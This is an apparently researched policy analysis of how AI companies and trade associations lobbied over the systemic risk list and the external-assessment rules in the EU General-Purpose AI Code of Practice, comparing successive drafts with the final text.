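# Industry lobbying over the systemic risk rules in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

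## How the Code was written and who could influence it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers, the companies that develop AI models and place them on the EU market, can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, organised the work. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Several of those companies, their trade associations and later the US government objected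 that the drafts went further than the law.

### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 gives providers of models "with systemic risk" four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The article does not list the risks or specify whether anyone outside the company must take part in the testing, so the drafters of the Code had to fill in those details.

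A model falls under these duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider may try to rebut this presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

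Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies that want a short list of risks can cite the word "specific", since many harms of AI do not depend on the most advanced capabilities, while organisations that want a long list can cite "fundamental rights". The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited outsiders to take part in the drafting, paraphrases the definition with "or" between its elements, so that specificity looks like one alternative among several. The statute prevails over the invitation, but the loose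 wording matters for what came later.

### What a signature is worth

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Unlike meeting a harmonised standard, following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which means regulators do not start from the assumption that it complies. For this reason, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited".

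According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it treats a signatory that needs time to implement every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act and must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, so a provider that did not intend to sign still had good reason to want a less demanding text.

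During the drafting, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, and give it "general validity" across the EU. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a think tank, urged the Commission to remember this power, which it could use without any company's signature. They argued that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed, which turned the threat of not signing into a bargaining tool. The 2026 amending law has since removed the power to approve codes, but the Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

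### The drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025

The choice of a code over detailed rules came out of earlier bargaining. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed applying untested norms to "foundation models", the term then used for the largest general-purpose models, and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the AI Act during the final talks, which were held in private.

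Article 56 of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. It also gave providers a slightly larger role than other participants. The AI Office "may invite" all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process".

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. The participants divided into four working groups, each under chairs and vice-chairs whom the AI Office had selected from independent experts:

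- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright.
- Working Group 2 dealt with the identification and assessment of systemic risks, including model evaluations.
- Working Group 3 dealt with technical measures to reduce those risks.
- Working Group 4 dealt with risk management and governance inside the companies.

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* names all thirteen experts. Matthias Samwald, who works on AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired Working Group 2. His vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, a researcher on AI standards at Oxford, and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped build the technical team of the UK AI Safety Institute and before that worked at DeepMind. Other groups had better-known chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led Working Group 3, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European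 Parliament, led Working Group 4. The AI Office had asked Samwald's group to detail a risk taxonomy, the list of risks that providers must assess, starting from the Office's own proposal.

The experts finished a first draft within seven weeks, on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025 (timeline in European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). After each draft the working groups met, participants sent written comments, and the chairs revised the text. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March.

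The May deadline passed without a final Code, and the AI Office emailed participants to expect the text "ahead of August 2025". The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. No public draft had appeared since March, so outsiders cannot follow the last round of changes step by step. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was adequate, as the European Commission notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

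### The companies and their associations

Four developers figure most in the disputes. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Microsoft, its longtime partner, builds AI into its office software. Google develops the Gemini models and sells access to them through its cloud business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, develops the Llama models.

Three trade associations took similar positions. CCIA Europe is the Brussels branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include several of the largest American technology firms. DOT Europe represents internet companies in Brussels. BSA, the Software Alliance, represents business software makers, including Microsoft.

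### Who had access to the drafters

In April 2025, before the final text existed, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, the most detailed account of how these companies reached the drafters. It is based on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers, some of them confidential. Neither campaign group is neutral. Corporate Europe Observatory says it aims to "expose and challenge" the privileged influence of corporations, and the investigation ends by calling on the Commission to stand firm against the industry. But its factual claims about access are specific, and the Commission's own documents confirm the central one.

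That claim concerns separate workshops where model providers met the chairs to discuss each draft, in addition to their seats in the working groups. Fifteen American companies were on the reported list of invitees. They made up nearly half of it, so the list had a little over thirty organisations, out of the nearly four hundred that the AI Office had approved. The AI Office had announced the workshops in its call of July 2024, explaining that providers were the Code's main addressees. It had also promised to keep the discussions transparent, for example by sharing minutes with all participants, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they received no minutes.

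The other organisations had more limited ways to take part. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online platform where participants could vote them up, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said that there was no chat function and that participants could only react with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before the AI Office had circulated it. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. They could send written comments like everyone else, but many relied on one or two people to follow the entire process.

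In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but the number of organisations is a poor measure of influence when the smaller group meets regularly with the people drafting the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical of the arrangement than the campaigners. He called it a possible compromise that gave civil society a place the Act did not guarantee and gave providers direct access.

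The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of extra workshops for providers. Regnier's quoted denial also addressed only access, not whether pressure from companies had weakened the text.

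The investigation also raised concerns about ties between large technology companies and the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud arm, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members.

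Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work could in principle bias what the chairs read, but the investigation gives no example of a summary that did so. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

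A more serious complaint about access came at the end of the drafting process. On 9 July 2025, the day before the Code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had sent the Commission written questions objecting to the late removal of public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act for the Parliament. In their letter, quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the members asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process when it had not consulted the Parliament on the changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

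As "reportedly" indicates, the lawmakers were repeating what others had told them. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar allegation nine days earlier, but about a few leading US companies, not most providers. If either version is right, some companies could comment on a text that nobody else outside the process had seen, during the months for which no public draft exists. A week later, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara still endorsed the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

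### How to tell whether lobbying changed the text

Better access gave providers an opportunity to influence the Code, but neither that access nor a draft moving in the direction a company wanted is enough to show that they did. For example, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. However, the drafters also had to respect the Act's definition of systemic risk and may have made the change for that reason.

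Judging whether lobbying caused a disputed change therefore means checking whether a company asked for it before the text changed, whether the next version included it, and whether anyone else asked for it or gave an independent reason for it. If a company's request came first and no other explanation turns up, lobbying is the most likely cause. If member states, independent researchers or the wording of the Act also supported the change, how much the companies contributed remains uncertain.

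## Which risks must be assessed

Article 55 does not specify any systemic risks, so the Code's risk list determines what providers of the most advanced models must test for. For each listed risk, a provider must examine its model in depth and define "risk tiers", levels of danger that help it decide whether the model is safe enough to release. It must examine other risks in depth only if it first concludes that they are systemic.

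### Four versions of the list

The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Its category on persuasion and manipulation was broad. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, gave election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge" as examples.

A month later the drafters cut the list to five. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they folded automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight". Signatories would "commit to treating" the five as systemic risks, but would only "commit to considering" a second group, which included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and interference with critical infrastructure. MediaLaws noted in *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* that it was unclear what difference the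 two verbs would make.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left four risks on the compulsory list. It moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. The final text has the same four compulsory risks.

| Risk | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
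|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | "Cyber offences" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | On the list | On the list | On the list, with accidents added | On the list, with accidents |
| Losing control of a model | "Loss of control" | "Loss of human oversight" | "Loss of control" | "Loss of control" |
| AI that automates AI research | Separate category | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Part of "loss of control" | Part of "loss of control" |
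| Manipulation | "Persuasion and manipulation" | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" |
| Discrimination | "Large-scale discrimination" | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Off the list, for "potential consideration" | Off the list, an example of a risk to look for |

Under the third draft, a provider had to select a risk from the appendix if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Critics called these risks "optional", which is not quite what the measure says, but the chairs encouraged that reading. Their summary of changes described the risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The provider would also apply both conditions itself. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 questioned the first condition, asking Corporate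 Europe Observatory, "But what is foreseeable?"

### What Google and Microsoft asked for

In confidential papers to EU member states, seen by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk. The two groups concluded that the competitors had coordinated their positions down to minute details. Coincidence is unlikely, but a text circulated by a shared trade association would produce the same match as direct contact. The groups do not date the papers, but the category name comes from the second draft, so the companies very probably made the request between December 2024 and March 2025, before the change.

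In December 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had by contrast asked for a broader discrimination category. CDT (2024) wanted to drop "large-scale" because it could lead to discrimination against small minorities getting lower priority, and "illegal" because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept both words.

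In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (April 2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list too, and instead encourage providers to consider it as a risk factor.

### The case for a short list

The legal argument against treating discrimination as a systemic risk rests on Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to the most advanced ones. The second draft's wording also made discrimination easier to challenge, because it traced discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, while it tied manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy.

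The chairs relied on the same condition when they shortened the list. In the third draft, they wrote that they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said some of the dropped risks were serious but better addressed by the AI Act's rules for finished systems or by EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

The chairs and vice-chairs kept to this reading after the drafting ended. In a statement accompanying the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks at the frontier. They wanted to keep the number of regulated companies at about 5 to 15, not to justify the treatment of discrimination. Even so, the statement suggests that the narrow reading was their own view and not just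 a concession to get companies to sign.

Microsoft relied on the specificity condition to argue against listing harmful manipulation, and added two other arguments. One was that a listed risk must be "assessable at model level", whereas manipulation depends heavily on how a company builds a model into a product. This argument has some force because the AI Act regulates models and systems separately, but Article 3(65) contains no such condition. The drafters used a similar condition to choose the risks for the second draft, then removed it from the third because such practical considerations could change and might depend on the provider.

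Microsoft's other, weaker argument was that Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. That ban covers what people do with finished systems, while Article 55 concerns whether a model makes large-scale harm possible. Cyber-attacks and biological weapons are also illegal, but the Code still requires providers to test whether their models would help someone carry out an attack.

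### The case for a longer list

Opponents of the short list relied above all on Recital 110, the part of the Act's preamble that explains systemic risk. It mentions harm to privacy, as well as harmful bias and discrimination that pose risks to individuals, communities or societies. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that legislators had intentionally taken the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's commitments for AI developers. Laura Caroli was in a position to know, since she worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser to Benifei.

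CDT set out the fullest legal case a week after the third draft appeared, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had added a second test: a model first has to qualify as having systemic risk, and then each of its risks has to stem from its most advanced capabilities. CDT thought the scale of a model's use should count too, because the Act treats systemic risk as growing with both capabilities and reach. It also disputed that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also become more prejudiced against it.

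CDT then went through the other laws that the chairs expected to fill the gap:

- The AI Act's rules for systems mostly bind "high-risk" uses, and a product built on an advanced model may fall outside them. Even where they apply, the maker of the product often cannot repair a fault in the underlying model.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights risks only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
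- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duty to assess such risks.
- Data protection law does apply to some models, but regulators decide case by case which ones.

CDT shows persuasively here that it was too optimistic to say these risks were "better addressed through other laws", but a gap in other laws does not by itself bring a risk within Article 3(65).

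About sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and The Future Society, protested in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They objected that the third draft let providers select risks instead of searching for them, and shifted responsibility to the companies that build products on the models. In an online explainer, the chairs had said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that these company frameworks were a poor guide to the law. Google's and Meta's, for instance, left out bias and discrimination.

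The objection with the most political weight came from people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March 2025, current and former lawmakers, with Benifei as the first signatory, wrote to Virkkunen that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. In the letter, which Fortune published in full, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code of practice. They warned that providers with "more extreme political positions" could distort European elections. Benifei met the AI Office's experts the same day and left optimistic that the changes could be reversed. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, told Fortune that the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone on the final version.

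The negotiators' memory of what they meant is useful evidence, but it cannot replace the text they passed, and a recital cannot remove a condition in an article. The word "specific" must therefore have some effect, but it does not exclude discrimination in every case, because advanced capabilities can lead people to trust models with decisions they would not have given to weaker ones. *EU AI Act* (2024), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, gives the example of a system sold as able to summarise a person's history well enough to assign unemployment benefits. On that view, whether discrimination must be assessed depends on the model and its likely uses, which supports a duty to investigate more than it supports either automatic inclusion or free choice.

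### Hugging Face's different complaint

Hugging Face thought the drafters had picked the wrong risks. In its comments on the first draft, it called loss of control "speculative", considered CBRN risks remote, and said that automated AI research was not in itself a risk. It found cyber-attacks and discrimination better grounded. It thought the list should also cover unintended harms from careless deployment on a huge scale, such as widespread outages after failures in AI-written code. Hugging Face suspected that the list followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers because those companies would more readily agree to it.

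After the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) asked the drafters to move CBRN risks, manipulation and loss of control to the non-compulsory list, at least until the first review of the Code. It shared Microsoft's aim on manipulation but gave a different reason. It argued that small, open developers could not prove they had tested properly for a risk that scientists had not yet agreed how to measure. Hugging Face has an interest in light duties for open developers, and its view of which risks were remote depended on the models and studies of early 2025. However, the chairs' explainer later gave companies' existing practice as a reason for the approach, which gives some support to Hugging Face's point about where the list came from.

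### What the final text requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two routes by which a risk enters the assessment. The four "specified systemic risks" enter automatically. The provider must also compile a list of other risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. This list must cover risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses the risks it has listed and decides which are systemic.

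A provider might find that its model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The second draft required it to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft allowed it not to do so if it judged that the problem was not specific to advanced capabilities. Under the final text, it has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks, analyse the risks it has listed, and describe the process in its report to the AI Office. It must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office, so the regulator can press the provider on discrimination. But specificity to high-impact capabilities remains an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, so the provider may still conclude that discrimination does not qualify and assess it no further.

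The final text therefore restores the duty to look for risks beyond the four specified ones, which the third draft had removed, but not the guarantee that providers will assess them. It drops the phrase "potential consideration" and adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that providers should examine. Even if a provider finds discrimination to be a systemic risk, it may use other criteria where risk tiers are unsuitable, an option it does not have for the four specified risks.

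Under the final Code, providers must "always" assess four specified systemic risks but identify any others themselves, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Torchio and Goodger (2025) were therefore too generous in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, when they welcomed the Code for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks.

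### Whether the requests changed the list

The request about discrimination meets the first two parts of the test for influence, because Google and Microsoft very probably made it before the third draft, and the third draft included the change they wanted. There was also an independent legal reason for the change, which the chairs stated at the time and repeated in July.

That reason does not explain the timing, though. The definition in Article 3(65) was the same in December, when the drafters put discrimination on the list although they named specificity as one of their considerations. The other EU laws they later pointed to also existed then. By March, however, the drafters had received another round of feedback, through 336 written submissions and workshops with providers. Company pressure probably contributed to the change, but the chairs could have reached the same result by reading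 the definition more strictly, and the available evidence does not show which mattered more.

Pressure from the other side also seems to have had an effect. The negotiators and civil society groups asked for fundamental rights to be put back into the compulsory assessment, and the final text partly met that request.

Microsoft's request about harmful manipulation failed, and the July text still lists it among the four risks that every provider must assess. The drafters rewrote the description and dropped a passage about what happens "when integrated into an AI system", which may have partly addressed Microsoft's complaint about mixing models with systems. But the new description covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions harm to democratic processes, which the third draft's version did not. Manipulation had a firmer legal basis than discrimination, because persuasion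 is a capability that can improve as models advance. Removing it would also have been much harder to defend after the negotiators' letter about elections.

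## Who must assess the risks, and how

Once a provider knows which systemic risks to assess, it has to test its model for them. The companies' main objection at this step was about who does the testing. Every public draft of the Code provided for external assessment, meaning testing by qualified people independent of the provider. The companies replied that the AI Act does not require this. The relevant passages of the Act are short, so external assessment is a good place to check the wider complaint that the Code went beyond the law.

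### External assessment in the drafts

The first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for such audits. According to Microsoft's comments in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the second draft also let outside evaluators ask for time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models.

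The European Commission published the third draft in March 2025. The draft required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless they could deem it "sufficiently safe". After release, they had to help outsiders carry out further "exploratory" assessments.

### The companies' objection

On the day the second draft appeared, CCIA Europe listed mandatory third-party assessment in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) among the ideas that lawmakers had "explicitly rejected" while negotiating the Act, but cited no vote or text to support this. The association warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. Three months later, negotiators of the Act also used the word "undemocratic", but they were complaining that the drafters had narrowed the law.

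Google and Microsoft made the argument to the German government, and their papers are in the German parliament's lobby register. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), shows that the company sent its paper to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists papers sent to the Economy Ministry on 10 February and 8 April. The companies had reason to lobby German ministries because Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which had to assess the Code. The register does not show whether the ministries passed the requests on to the drafters.

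In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google argued that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's "risk-based approach", could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. It added that "independent testing should be preferred", without explaining how this differs from third-party testing. The first argument is weak because the requirement applied only to models that the Act itself classifies as posing systemic risk. The drafters could address the practical concerns about intellectual property and bottlenecks without dropping the requirement.

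Microsoft's objections broadened over time. In February it mainly objected to the terms of access, which it said went far beyond the "still-evolving norms" of letting selected assessors examine models under strict conditions. It wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked for the Code to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders could assess these risks, and that nobody had established how to tell whether an external test was valid.

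The trade associations argued mainly that the Code went further than the AI Act. In *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, Kroet quoted Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, who said that third-party assessment before and after release was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's policy blog, Disruptive Competition Project, argued that a Code stricter than the Act would leave signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. Signatories may be worse off on testing, but companies that do not sign must still show that their own methods are adequate.

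### What the AI Act says about testing

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, adds that providers should test their models "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

The companies were therefore right that no article of the Act requires a provider to use external testers. Microsoft went further, telling the ministry that the recital "explicitly allows providers to choose" between internal and external testing. The recital is not explicit about that. "As appropriate" could leave the choice to the provider, or it could mean that internal testing alone is not enough where external testing is appropriate. On the second reading, someone has to define when external testing is appropriate, and a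 code of practice is a natural place to do so. Under Article 56, codes are expected to cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing systemic risks.

The word "or" in the recital gives Microsoft's reading some support, because it presents internal and external testing as alternatives. The final Code, however, requires external evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations".

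Even if lawmakers rejected a legal duty to use outside assessors, as CCIA Europe argues, they could still have left room for a commitment to use them in a voluntary code. The association had a fair concern that a voluntary commitment could become a general expectation, because the AI Office also uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that do not sign. However, Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, endorsed the final Code with its external evaluations included, which makes it hard to argue that they overturned what lawmakers had agreed. The Code asks for more than the Act's minimum but does not contradict the Act.

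### The case for outside testing

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), by Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, made the fullest case for a mandatory rule. It appeared nine days after the third draft. Its main argument concerns conflicts of interest. A company that wants to release a model has a financial reason to find it safe, and testing a general-purpose model leaves the tester much discretion over methods. Soder and Oueslati wrote that relying on internal testing alone is like letting providers write and grade their own tests. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit motives had undermined internal checks.

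They also pointed out that the Digital Services Act subjects very large online platforms to external scrutiny every year, and that other EU laws require third-party assessment of syringes and boilers. These comparisons show that outside checks are normal in the EU, even for sensitive technology, but not that the AI Act requires them. CCIA Europe could cite the Digital Services Act in support of its own position, because lawmakers wrote the audit duty into that law and left it out of the AI Act.

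Another argument for independent testing is that it would give firms that build products on these models information they could not obtain alone. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large AI company's terms. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, likewise compared the models to car engines, which regulators check for safety once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains them.

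Soder and Oueslati accepted Microsoft's point that the field was young, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that new testing organisations would enter the market only if they could count on demand, so the Code should require outside assessment by default and exempt a provider only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. Their proposal addresses the shortage of assessors well, but it does less to address Microsoft's doubts about whether external tests are valid, since more testers do not automatically produce better tests. To address those doubts, they proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators. The final Code contains no accreditation scheme, so providers still select their own evaluators, but the evaluators must be financially independent of the provider, and the provider must explain its choice to the AI Office.

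### What Microsoft asked for and what it got

Microsoft's April paper named a measure and proposed a change for each complaint, so its requests can be compared in detail with the final text, which the European Commission published three months later. Six of the requests concern how providers assess and monitor risks.

| Subject and measure | Third draft (Microsoft's description) | Microsoft's request | Final text | Outcome |
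|---|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment before and after release (II.11) | Required at both stages | Make it optional | Required before release, with two exceptions; after release, outside evaluators get free access unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" | Refused |
| Early adequacy report (II.9.2) | Details of a model's expected capabilities, risks and safeguards, four weeks after notification | Remove it and move the useful parts to other documents | No separate report; the provider's general safety framework must be ready within four weeks, and a report on the model normally by its release | Granted |
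| Evaluators' qualifications and access (II.4.11) | Set qualifications, such as a PhD, and an emphasis on access to a model's inner workings | Make qualifications optional and access flexible | Qualifications are "indicative"; access must be "adequate" and include inner workings "as appropriate" | Partly granted |
| Evaluation in several languages (II.4.8) | Tests in all major European languages for multilingual models | Only languages the provider claims to support | No specific duty to test in several languages | Granted |
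| Monitoring after release (II.4.14) | Monitoring at system level, for breaches of use restrictions or in the provider's own products | Encourage a range of methods and do not prescribe system-level ones | Most methods are examples, but providers must monitor the model in their own AI systems | Partly granted |
| Near misses (II.12.2) | Track, document and report them | Make this voluntary | No separate reports, but serious incident reports must cover connected patterns, such as data on near misses | Partly granted |

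Of the industry's requests, the one about the early adequacy report most closely matches the final text. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Microsoft argued that a report four weeks after that notification would often be premature and misleading, because the most useful tests come after training. The drafters dropped the report and moved some of its content to the documents Microsoft had suggested. For example, the final Code by Samwald and colleagues requires a provider to estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. Microsoft's reasoning was sound on this point, so the chairs may have accepted it on its merits.

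In February, Microsoft had also objected to reporting every six months on whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The final text requires providers to assess both at least once a year. They must still update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

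The final text gave Microsoft more than it had asked for on languages, as no measure requires providers to test their models in more than one. This could matter for safety if, for example, a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hungarian. Providers must still match the skill of likely attackers in their tests, which could lead them to try other languages.

The change on near misses is more limited. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a power grid and an engineer stops the attack. The provider does not have to report the near miss by itself, but it may have to update its risk report if the event undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe. If a similar attack later succeeds, the provider must also report any pattern that can reasonably be linked to the incident. Microsoft did not get the limit to "confirmed" serious incidents that it wanted, because providers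 must also report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused serious harm.

Microsoft and CCIA also objected to duties that extended beyond the model to the system level, meaning the finished products built on it. CCIA complained on its blog that providers could not see how other firms used their models. The final text keeps the duty to test a model in its expected context of use, but the duty covers existing uses of similar models only if the provider knows of them. This meets CCIA's complaint, but it does not confine the tests to the model alone, which is what Microsoft had wanted.

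The matches do not prove that Microsoft caused the changes. It sent its paper to the ministry on 8 April, nine days after comments on the third draft had closed, although it may have raised the same points with the drafters directly. CCIA's blog also criticised the rules on evaluation teams, and fifteen European digital associations, in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and asked for further simplification. The chairs had said they expected the final Code to be clearer than the third draft.

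### When a provider can do without external evaluators

Under the final text, a provider may release a model without external evaluations if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if the provider started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified. Both exceptions apply to each systemic risk separately.

To use the comparison, the provider needs a safe reference model. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Any later model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must already have the report. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

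The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, both for general capabilities and for those relevant to the risk, though the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

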